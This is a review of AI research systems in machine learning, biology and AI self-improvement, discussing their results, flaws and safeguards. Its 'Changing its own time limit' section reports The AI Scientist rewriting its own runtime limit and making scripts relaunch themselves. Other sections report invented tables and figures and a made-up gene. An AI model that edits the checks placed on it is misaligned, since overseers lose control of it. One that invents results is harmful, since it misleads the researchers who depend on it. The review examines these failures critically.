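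The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. About two of three typical workshop submissions would therefore have been accepted, so one acceptance out of three is below average. The developers' own reviewers also judged that only the accepted paper met the workshop's standard and that none of the three met the main conference's.

People did not edit the papers, but they did a lot of selecting. The table shows how many candidates each submission came from.

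| Submission | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Passed review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A penalty meant to improve generalization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | No |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | No |

The developers chose ideas that suited the workshop and looked achievable. They dropped attempts whose code had errors or didn't match the hypothesis, and write-ups with broken citations or missing figures. They also prepared the pest dataset. The idea counts come from the 2026 supplement. In their earlier preprint, Yamada and colleagues described two batches of about twenty ideas each.

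The developers reply that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, plus many worse ones, at a higher cost. They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They also wanted to see whether the system could get at least one paper through review, and did not try to measure how often it would.

That is a fair description of the experiment, but checking whether code matches a hypothesis is skilled scientific work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging such systems on new discoveries and on how much human work is hidden in the result. By that standard, the selection is part of the result, and the experiment shows what the system and its developers could achieve together.

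Papers from two other companies' systems, Carl and Zochi, also went through human review around the same time. The AI Scientist's developers say that people edited parts of Carl's papers, and that people made the figures and steered the experiments for Zochi's.

### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper describes a test of whether a training penalty helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network had to compute short sums such as 3 + 5, and the penalty discouraged large changes between its representations of neighbouring symbols. The paper reports that the penalty didn't help, so it suited a workshop on negative results.

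The developers inspected the code and found that the system had drawn the training and test questions from the same small set without removing duplicates. They regenerated the data ten times and reported that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

The real overlap was probably close to 100%. The check used nine digits and two operators, which allow only 162 different questions, and 1,000 random training examples would include nearly all of them. One would expect a figure of 57% from counting each repeated question once and then dividing by all 200 test questions. The experiment therefore hardly tested new combinations, and its negative result is weak evidence about the paper's question.

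The paper also wrongly states that adding an attention mechanism made little difference, although its own figure shows accuracy rising to 100%. The developers reran this comparison and got 100% with attention and 85% without. *Position* (2026) is about this kind of failure, in which AI scientists defend general claims that their own data contradict.

Two of the three workshop reviewers allowed the developers to publish their reviews. Both reviewers responded sensibly to the paper as written, asking for a better explanation of the penalty or for broader experiments, but neither mentioned the duplicated questions or the misreported comparison. A reviewer could find the duplicates only by looking at how the program generated its data, so passing peer review is weak evidence that an automated experiment was sound.

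### An outside evaluation

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the first version. A third-year computer science student set it up with GPT-4o to study how recommendation algorithms could use less energy. The researchers supplied two ideas, and the system generated ten more.

The AI Scientist labelled all twelve ideas as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small portions of data. Another was a method that the researchers had supplied from recent publications, which were on Semantic Scholar under the same name. Beel and colleagues think the system's novelty check relies too much on matching keywords.

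Five of the twelve ideas failed because of coding errors, and some of the working experiments did not test what they were supposed to. In one, the system planned to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout. In another, it claimed success at saving energy because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds. It did not check whether such a small difference could be due to chance, or discuss the increase in memory use.

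Four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper had five references, and one still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. This fits the developers' later finding that GPT-4o rejects most good papers, so the switch to o4-mini probably fixed that problem.

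Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that each paper cost only about $6 and took only about 3.5 hours of human work. They tested one topic, one small dataset and one language model, so the failure rates may not apply to other uses. The second version of the system has since replaced much of the design they criticized.

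### Problems the developers found

The developers report many of the same faults in both versions. Different runs often produce very similar ideas, and the more creative ideas are often too hard for the system to implement correctly. Its comparisons may be unfair because it struggles to give competing methods equal computing time or equally large networks. In language-modelling experiments, it sometimes leaked information about later tokens, the same flaw that the Stanford group had to fix in its own task.

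Early versions invented whole tables of ablation results when they had no data for them. Explicit instructions reduced this, but the system still makes up smaller details. One paper from the first version states that the experiments ran on V100 processors, when they ran on H100s. The same paper reports a "3.3% improvement" on a measure that rose from 0.090 to 0.093, although lower values are better. Its main table matched the experiment logs exactly.

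That paper also reports a real gain with a doubtful explanation. Its method splits a small image-generation-style network, trained on two-dimensional shapes, into one branch for overall structure and one for fine detail. The results improved, but the developers found nothing in the code that clearly made the branches specialize this way. They suspect the network benefited from having two parts that could divide the work in some other way. The automated reviewer only partly identified the problem.

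The novelty check can also fail by giving a high rating to an idea that leads to no useful research. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, cite a study in which the ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. Their tool splits a novelty claim into the problem, method, main insight and area of application, and compares each with earlier papers. This should catch more rediscoveries than searching for similar titles, although they evaluated the tool with automated judges and didn't carry out the ideas.

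Some of the system's ideas hold up. One of its early papers was about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data. The paper proposed studying this by tracking how simply one could describe the network. A human team later published much the same idea in a physics journal, and the developers acknowledge that the team carried it out better.

The AI Scientist's developers advise readers to treat the generated papers as hints about what might be worth studying rather than take them at face value. They also expect many of the faults to disappear as models improve, because papers written with newer models received higher scores. But those scores come from their own reviewer and cover only three to six papers per model. Since the reviewer sees only the text, a model that writes more convincingly could score higher without making fewer experimental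 errors.

According to The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions*, peer review at *Nature* led the developers to tone down their claims about automation and describe more of the system's weaknesses.

### Changing its own time limit

The first version could edit its experiment code and sometimes did so to get around restrictions. When one experiment ran past its two-hour limit, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making the program faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script start itself again, which led to an endless chain of new processes. A third script saved a copy of the network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

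In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, the developers reply that such attempts are currently easy to spot and fix. They worry more about what a more capable and deceptive system might do. The edits show that a limit offers little protection if the system can rewrite it. But raising a time limit is also a common way to fix a program that keeps timing out, so the model may not have been trying to escape control.

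The developers acknowledge that they barely isolated the system from the computer it ran on. They now recommend running it in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, restricting its internet access, and setting limits it cannot change on its storage and processes.

### The load on peer review

A system like this can produce papers much faster than people can review them. The developers report in *AI Finds A Way* that The AI Scientist generated hundreds of papers in a week, several times the 43 that the ICLR workshop reviewed. At $10–15 each, 100 papers would cost at most $1,500 to generate, but they would need 300 human reviews if each had three reviewers, as the successful workshop paper did. This calculation covers what one system could do and doesn't show how many such papers venues actually receive.

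Lu, Lu and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm reviewers, add noise to the literature and let people inflate their publication records. Many of the faults described above also take a lot of work to find. A reviewer can spot a missing conclusion in seconds, but has to read the code to find duplicated test questions or run it to find an invented number. Beel and colleagues add that someone who only skims such a paper may not be able to tell it from a person's work.

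In early 2025, the rules on AI use mostly concerned help with writing. The ACM, a large computing association that publishes journals and conference papers, allowed authors to use AI to produce text, images, tables and code. Its policies did not yet cover papers for which an AI system had done the whole study. Beel and colleagues argued that venues should not accept fully automated papers for now, and that any AI-generated study should come with a complete log of its prompts, code changes and abandoned experiments. Such a log would make it easier to see how many attempts it took to get a published result.

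The ICLR workshop had stricter conditions, but they applied only to that experiment. The organizers consented, reviewers could opt out, and the papers could not be published even if they passed review. The developers also watermark the papers they generate and want all AI-generated papers to be labeled. They leave open whether reviewers should see the label before judging a paper, since it might bias them against good work. Labels also depend on authors being honest, and the code for both versions is public.

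Automated reviewers could take over some of the work, and the developers suggest using them to filter out flawed papers before people read them. Their own test shows that such a filter would be limited. Among papers from 2025, the automated reviewer would have let through 52 of every 100 that ICLR had rejected and turned away 17 of every 100 that ICLR had accepted. It might do worse on automated papers, because it was tested on papers by people, who rarely invent their results, and it cannot see the code or logs that would reveal when a system has invented them.

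## Biology: hypotheses ranked by judges and tested in the laboratory

The AI Scientist's experiments are computer programs that each finish within an hour or two. Experiments on living cells take much longer. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested possible eye drugs on a layer of retinal cells that had to mature for a week before each experiment.

Delays like this rule out the huge searches that worked in mathematics. TTT-Discover ran 50 rounds of 512 attempts on each problem, and at a week per round, one run would take almost a year. A laboratory can test dozens of compounds side by side, but each test uses cells, chemicals and staff time. Ghareeb and colleagues tested 15 treatments in all. Results also vary between dishes of cells, so researchers repeat each test, often three times, which leaves less money to test new ideas.

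Failed laboratory experiments are also harder to learn from than failed programs. A program that crashes usually produces an error log that points to the faulty line. If a drug does nothing to a dish of cells, the idea may be wrong, but the dose may also be too low, the cells may be the wrong type, or the drug may never have reached its target.

Fang, Zitnik and colleagues call this kind of feedback sparse, delayed and noisy, and expect that biomedical systems will need to reason over days to months. For now, most systems generate many hypotheses, rank them with a language model, and send only a handful to the laboratory, so the success of the experiments depends heavily on how good the ranking is.

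### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist, which Google first presented in 2025 as its "AI co-scientist", takes a research goal in plain language and produces a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. Scientists choose the goal and can add constraints, papers or hypotheses of their own. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that all run on Gemini 2.0 but have different instructions:

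- The Generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
- The Reflection agent reviews them. A quick check removes obvious failures, and a fuller review uses web search. A further review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately.
- The Ranking agent runs a tournament between hypotheses.
- The Proximity agent identifies similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and arrange matches.
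- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
- The Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

Like AlphaEvolve, Co-Scientist keeps the model's weights fixed and improves a pool of candidates over time, but its scores come from a language model's judgment.

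Web search was essential for judging novelty. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent ideas from already public papers, it rated the ideas' novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without search and 2.38 with search.

### The Elo tournament

The Ranking agent scores hypotheses with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, and the agent compares two at a time and picks a winner. It judges leading hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns and weaker ones in a single quick comparison. The debates take more computation, but they nearly eliminated the agent's tendency to favour whichever hypothesis came second in the prompt.

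The standard Elo formula first computes each side's expected result:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After the match, the rating changes according to how far the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) differs from the expected one:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

K sets how much one match can change a rating. Suppose K is 32, a common value in chess, and a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is matched against an established one rated 1,400. The new hypothesis has an expected result of about 0.24.

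| Outcome | New hypothesis | Established hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New hypothesis wins | 1,224.3 | 1,375.7 |
| New hypothesis loses | 1,192.3 | 1,407.7 |

When the lower-rated hypothesis wins a match, the ratings change about three times as much as when the higher-rated one wins. This lets a strong new hypothesis rise quickly, and Co-Scientist also gives new and top-ranked hypotheses priority for matches.

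Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. The ideas could have been getting better, but the agents that write hypotheses may also partly be learning what the judge rates highly, because the Meta-review agent gives them feedback on patterns from the debates.

### Do higher-rated hypotheses tend to be right?

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal and grouped its answers by Elo rating. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and choosing the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. This is evidence that the judge can recognise a correct answer, but all of these questions can be answered from existing knowledge.

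A second test was closer to research. The developers took 200 biology papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff, hid them from its search tool, and asked for the hypothesis behind each one. They then used AUC to measure how well the Reflection agent's review scores separated correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The reviews reached 0.521, or 0.597 with the Meta-review agent's advice. This test used review scores rather than Elo ratings, but the results suggest that a language model's judgment is much weaker when nobody has published the answer.

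Human experts only slightly preferred Co-Scientist's proposals to those of three ordinary models. They ranked the four systems' outputs on 11 research goals without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5.

For cancer drugs, the developers also compared Co-Scientist's review scores with experimental data from DepMap, a public database that records which genes cancer cells need to survive. Over about 40,000 pairs of drugs and cancers, the scores tended to be higher when the cancer depended on the drug's target. The developers meant this only as a quick sanity check, so they did not exclude genes that are essential to nearly all cells, including healthy ones.

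### Co-Scientist in the laboratory

People ran all of Co-Scientist's laboratory tests, and experts selected many of the candidates. For the first leukemia tests, oncologists picked five drugs from the system's top 30.

| Project | Tested | Positive results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leukemia, existing drugs | 5 | 3 |
| Leukemia, drugs with no earlier evidence for this use | 3 | 1 |
| Leukemia, combinations of two or three drugs | 7 | 5 in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
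| Liver fibrosis, new targets | 3 | 2 |

The targets in the liver project were proteins that control gene activity. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown models of liver tissue. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

In the first leukemia group, binimetinib worked at very low concentrations in three of the four cell lines. In an earlier clinical trial, however, binimetinib alone did little for heavily treated patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to previously untreated patients, but a cell experiment can't show whether it would help them.

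Of the three drugs with no earlier evidence, only KIRA6 succeeded. It halved the viability of one leukemia line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a non-leukemic control line. This 18-fold gap is promising, but two other leukemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 harmed the control cells at lower concentrations than it harmed those two lines. The reported failures of the other two drugs were in the line least sensitive to KIRA6, so a different choice of cells could easily have changed the number of successes.

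These success rates reflect the experts' choices as well as the system's ranking. The leukemia tests also had no comparison group of drugs that experts chose without Co-Scientist, so it is hard to tell how much the system helped. Gottweis and colleagues report that it saved time. An expert spent less than an hour writing the goal for the leukemia project and about three hours reviewing the results.

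In another case, researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread to so many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA use tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which matched the researchers' finding. This is an impressive result on a real research question, but it is a single case, and the researchers may have framed the question in a helpful way because they knew the answer.

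### Robin and a possible eye treatment

Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the experimental data and uses the results to propose the next round of experiments. People chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, as the disease to study. Robin then reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. A language-model judge ranked the proposals, and the top one was to help retinal cells clear away debris.

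Robin next proposed 30 existing drugs, which the judge also ranked by comparing them in pairs. This resembled an Elo tournament, but the software computed all the ratings together at the end. Researchers tested the top five candidates, replacing Robin's suggested test material with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. The best-supported drug was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Given these results, Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. One of these, ripasudil, did better than Y-27632. It also blocks ROCK and is used to treat glaucoma in Japan.

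It is unclear how much better ripasudil was than no drug. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, reported that ripasudil increased bead uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues say that the two methods were similar except that the human analyst subtracted a minimal background signal, but that can't explain a fourfold difference. Both analyses showed that the drug helped, but a system trained on such numbers would receive very different rewards depending on who did the analysis.

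Finch can analyse a dataset up to ten times and combine the results, which reduces random variation but would not correct a mistake that most of the runs share. The agent also relies heavily on instructions from experts in each type of data.

To prepare the judge, FutureHouse had experts compare pairs of hypotheses and used a language model to turn their choices into a prompt. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. Guessing would give 50%, so the experts were not a very stable standard. The comparison also measures only agreement with the experts' opinions, not whether the judge's choices succeed in the laboratory.

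*Nature* published a later version in May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue and are usually more realistic than long-established cell lines.

The idea was a fairly small step. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps retinal cells from human donors clear debris, and other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease. The team accepts that this was not a leap like AlphaGo's move 37, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. But an unsurprising idea can still lead to a useful treatment, and drug developers have often taken years to notice connections already in the literature.

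### The Chalmers yeast system

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden automated the laboratory work as well. They added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a drug-discovery robot that Ross King's group had built after its yeast robot, Adam (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the software generates hypotheses without a language model. It starts with about 60,000 facts about yeast in a logical format. It finds patterns in them, such as a group of mutants that are all unusually sensitive to lithium, and uses statistics to link each pattern to the level of an amino acid in the cells. For example, if lithium-sensitive yeast tends to contain little arginine, then adding arginine might protect it. This method produced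 1,933 hypotheses.

The researchers set the scope, and the software selected the hypotheses with the strongest statistical link. Language models then designed the experiments and translated them into instructions for the robots. Each experiment measured growth with and without a supplement and a source of stress. A different supplement served as a control to check that the effect was specific. People prepared solutions, sometimes moved plates between machines, and reviewed each proposed experiment for safety.

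| Supplement and stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | No clear change | No |
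| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | No clear change | No |

Three of the nine predictions held up. The last one needed no new experiment because the system had already stored data on proline, the control in the aminoadipate test.

Each hypothesis has two parts, that the supplement builds up inside the cells and that this build-up changes their resistance. The system measured both, which gives more information about a failure than a growth test alone would. In the lithium experiment, for example, arginine built up, so the hypothesis was probably wrong about the effect on resistance. Only the caffeine hypothesis was right on both parts. Glutamate lowered resistance to spermine as predicted but did not clearly build up, and Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that a substance the cells make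 from glutamate was responsible.

The system derived the aminoadipate hypothesis from its own data. It analysed the cells from the first formic acid experiment and, from the substances associated with better growth, picked the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. The follow-up found a partial protective effect. But aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast. If one has already stopped most of the growth, the other can't reduce it by much more, and this can look like protection. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the result.

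### Training on rubrics

Co-Scientist, Robin and the Chalmers system all use results without changing a model's weights. Training a model on laboratory outcomes would take far more experiments than any of them ran. It is easier to train on a judge model's rubric scores, as Faraday did.

The biotechnology company Owkin used this method to train Qwen3-8B to propose targets for cancer drugs. Five language-model judges with web access scored each proposal for novelty, scientific rationale, how easily a drug could act on the target, clinical feasibility and likely revenue. The combined score was the reward for training with GRPO. *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* is the company's own account and reports no laboratory tests.

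Training took three hours on two processors and raised the average score on new questions from 0.47 to 0.63. GPT-5 scored 0.57 without special training. The small model learned to satisfy the rubric, but its targets may not be better, because the score used no experimental or patient data.

With help from its own experts, Owkin tested whether each judge gave the same idea the same score every time and whether it could separate good ideas from excellent ones. As with Faraday's judge, consistent scores can still be wrong. The judges did well at scoring revenue and how easily a drug could act on a target, but their scores for novelty and clinical feasibility were noisier.

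At one point in training, Owkin's model proposed the same target, CXCR4, for every type of cancer. The Stanford ideator had also collapsed onto a few safe ideas, but it received the same prompt each time. Owkin's prompts covered different cancers, so varied prompts are not enough to prevent mode collapse if one answer scores well on all of them. Owkin had left out GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and says that restoring it kept the proposals varied.

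The model also proposed targeting "TREG3R", a gene that doesn't exist, in liver cancer. The proposal had a convincing explanation and received a high novelty score. Owkin now checks every target against a table of known genes before it reaches the judges and gives invalid ones a reward of 0. This check takes little compute and reliably catches invented genes, but it can't detect false claims about real ones.

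*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a stricter rubric for research ideas in general. The judge scores each requirement 0 or 1, and must give a 0 if it is unsure or the idea is too vague. For each 0, it must copy the exact passage that falls short, explain the problem and suggest a specific change. A person or program can easily check that the passage appears in the idea, and the model gets more information than it would from a score alone. But a barely adequate answer and an excellent one both earn a 1, so a model could learn to mention every requirement without having a good idea.

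### Safety and the decisions left to people

A system that suggests biological experiments could help someone cause harm. Co-Scientist screens research goals before it starts and reviews the resulting hypotheses for safety. Gottweis and colleagues tested the screening with 1,200 dangerous goals on 40 topics and about 2,000 harmless ones. They report that it passed every check, but call the test preliminary. Language models helped write the goals, and these may be easier to recognise than a request from someone who hides their purpose. Screening goals alone also won't catch a dangerous hypothesis that comes from a harmless goal.

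Restricting access also offers some protection. Google has kept Co-Scientist's full code private, partly for safety reasons, and offers the system to selected research groups. FutureHouse has made Robin's components openly available, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International. Open code makes the work easier to reproduce, but a developer can't withdraw it from someone who misuses it, so the laboratories that would run the experiments become a more important safeguard.

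Robots add the risk of accidents. The Chalmers group found that its language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect when a hypothesis combined several conditions. In a written proposal, this wastes a reader's time, but a similar mistake in a robot's instructions could make it use the wrong chemical or dose. Limiting which materials a robot can use, and how much, would reduce the danger, as long as the model can't change those limits.

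The developers of these systems expect people to keep making the most important decisions. King lists research priorities, the wider interpretation of results and ethical oversight. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose the experiments while the AI keeps a record linking every result to its hypothesis. People also have to decide how much a result proves. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns that a hypothesis specific enough to test can be mistaken for a broader discovery. A drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue or because it harms healthy organs. Nature Asia notes that Robin's drug candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

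Some of the remaining human work is routine. Brunnsåker and colleagues think better robots could take over the plate transfers, and software could eventually do the safety reviews by consulting chemical databases and laboratory rules. They describe automating the reviews as an open research problem. It is also riskier than automating the transfers, because the reviews let a person stop a dangerous experiment before it starts.

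## AI systems that do research on AI

Research on AI can improve the systems that do the research. When a discovery system finds a better way to train language models, its developers can use that method to train the model that runs the next search. In contrast, if Robin discovers an eye treatment, the discovery may help patients, but it doesn't make Robin any better at finding the next drug.

In a self-improvement loop, an improvement makes the next model better at research, and that model finds further improvements. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but this is one step rather than a loop, and even ten savings of that size would add up to less than 10%. According to FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), OpenAI said that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to engineer itself, which is also just one step.

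Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they define it differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses it more broadly in a passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He describes a spectrum from mundane help, such as models writing code to filter training data, to "full RSI", in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. No AI system is yet capable of full RSI.

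### ASI-Evolve's research cycle

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, March 2026) applied evolutionary search to the design of AI models, the preparation of their training data, and the reinforcement-learning algorithms that train them.

Each round has four steps, called learn, design, experiment and analyze. The software first picks some earlier attempts from its database and looks up related entries in a "cognition base", a collection of notes drawn mostly from research papers. A language model then writes a new program and the reasons for trying it. The software runs the program, using quick tests to stop bad candidates early. Finally, a component called the analyzer reads the full logs and writes a short report for later rounds. The analysis matters more in AI research than in mathematics because a training run produces loss curves, timings and scores on many benchmarks, which are too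 long to put into every prompt.

Xu and colleagues tested the cognition base and the analyzer on circle packing, with three runs per setting. The search started slowly without the cognition base but eventually caught up. Without the analyzer, it started well and then usually stalled. Both components therefore seem useful, but circle packing has a fast, exact evaluator, so the results are weak evidence of how much the components help when each experiment is a training run.

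### Better model designs

In a standard transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. In linear attention designs, it grows only in proportion to the length. Xu and colleagues asked ASI-Evolve to improve on one of these designs, DeltaNet, and gave the system about 150 notes from 100 papers. Before each training run, an agent checked that the new design stayed within the computation limit and didn't leak information from later tokens, the flaw that had affected the Stanford experiments.

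The search trained small models with about 20 million parameters. The score combined benchmark results with a language model's rating of the design's complexity, efficiency and originality. Promising designs went on to a second test at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average scores for the best two and for two human designs.

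| Design | Benchmarks used in the search | Held-out benchmarks | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (ASI-Evolve) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet (ASI-Evolve) | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |

All five designs beat DeltaNet overall, so the gains held up at a much larger scale. Xu and colleagues emphasize that the best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, leads DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead. But most of that lead comes from the benchmarks that guided the search, where FusionGatedFIRNet gained 1.52 points. It gained only 0.25 points on the held-out benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

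ASI-Evolve's higher-scoring designs may also run more slowly than the best human ones, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because the system designs the attention step but doesn't write optimized code for the chip. This matters because speed is the main reason to use linear attention.

About half of the designs came from ideas in the cognition base, and 38% built on the system's own earlier results. Only 10% were novel, and just 6.6% of the 105 that beat DeltaNet were. So the system made progress mostly by recombining known ideas, much as AlphaEvolve did in mathematics.

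### Cleaner training data

For the second task, ASI-Evolve wrote instructions for cleaning different categories of Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text. Because training a model to test every set of instructions would have been very expensive, the software applied each set to 500 documents instead. A language model then compared 50 of those documents before and after cleaning and scored each one from 1 to 10.

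Xu and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter models on the original and cleaned text. The average score over 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17 to 44.13. DCLM, the best human-curated collection they tested, reached 42.42.

Four multiple-choice tests of general and medical knowledge account for 88% of the total gain over the original text. On MMLU, for example, the score rose from 27.5 to 46.1. The model trained on the original text did little better than random guessing on all four, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Scores on six other benchmarks fell slightly. The cleaning clearly helped in some areas, but the average overstates how broad the improvement was.

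### Better reinforcement-learning algorithms

The third task was to improve GRPO. Over 300 rounds, ASI-Evolve tested its ideas by training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Ten of its algorithms beat GRPO, and three of them also gave statistically significant improvements across all the subjects tested when Xu and colleagues used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model.

The best algorithm raised accuracy from 82.0% to 85.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and from 20.0% to 31.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the larger percentage gain there amounts to three or four more correct answers.

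One of the successful algorithms compares each answer with every other answer in its group instead of with the group's average:

advantage of A = average over the other answers B of tanh(reward of A − reward of B)

The tanh function squeezes any difference into the range from −1 to 1. The four attempts in the earlier GRPO example, with rewards of 0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, would get advantages of about −0.77, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.33. Like GRPO, this method mainly separates failures from successes, but it doesn't magnify tiny differences in score.

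*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system given the same task. Gemini 3 Pro proposes changes to GRPO, implements them, and writes a diagnosis of each training run. The system tested GRPO and 63 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best variant raised a weighted average of scores on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5.

About 70% of that gain comes from the 2025 AIME, where the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, a difference of five problems out of 30. On the three largest benchmarks, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.2 points. POISE used this same weighted average to choose which algorithms to develop, so the winner's score probably overstates its advantage.

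One change in POISE's winning algorithm fixes a flaw that can teach the model to repeat wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers in a group are badly formatted and score −1, while the other half are well formatted but wrong and score 0. The average is −0.5, so the well-formatted wrong answers get a positive advantage. The change, called validity masking, computes the average from the well-formatted answers only.

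The explanation for the other main change is less convincing. POISE's diagnosis is that "analytic-variance scaling" strengthens the signal from rare successes. But the formula in the paper is the standard deviation that GRPO already uses, written differently and with a minimum value added. It differs from the scaling rule in an earlier variant that POISE was building on, but the improvement over GRPO must have another cause, such as the stricter formatting penalty that POISE introduced at the same time, or chance. Xia and colleagues caution that POISE's diagnoses are hypotheses, since they didn't test each change separately.

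### How far the results scale

An improvement in a small model is useful for building the next generation only if it also works in a large one.

| Target | Models trained during the search | Largest test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model design (ASI-Evolve) | 20 million parameters | 1.3 billion |
| Training data (ASI-Evolve) | None | 3 billion |
| Reinforcement learning (ASI-Evolve) | 4 billion | 14 billion |
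| Reinforcement learning (POISE) | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

ASI-Evolve's designs and algorithms held up in models many times larger than those used in the search. This is better evidence than the Stanford pre-training experiments provided, but all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Xia and colleagues list tests at other scales as future work.

Neither project completed the loop. Xu and colleagues call their system closed-loop because each experiment's results guide the next, but the models they trained did not take over the search. A 1.3-billion-parameter model would have been much worse at research than the model that designed it.

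### Measurements inside OpenAI

A loop would most likely begin in the leading companies' research, because they can build improvements into their own next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. The table shows the share completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

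| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in success rates since March doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. Success rates would go up even with the same model if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents, but the figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder work.

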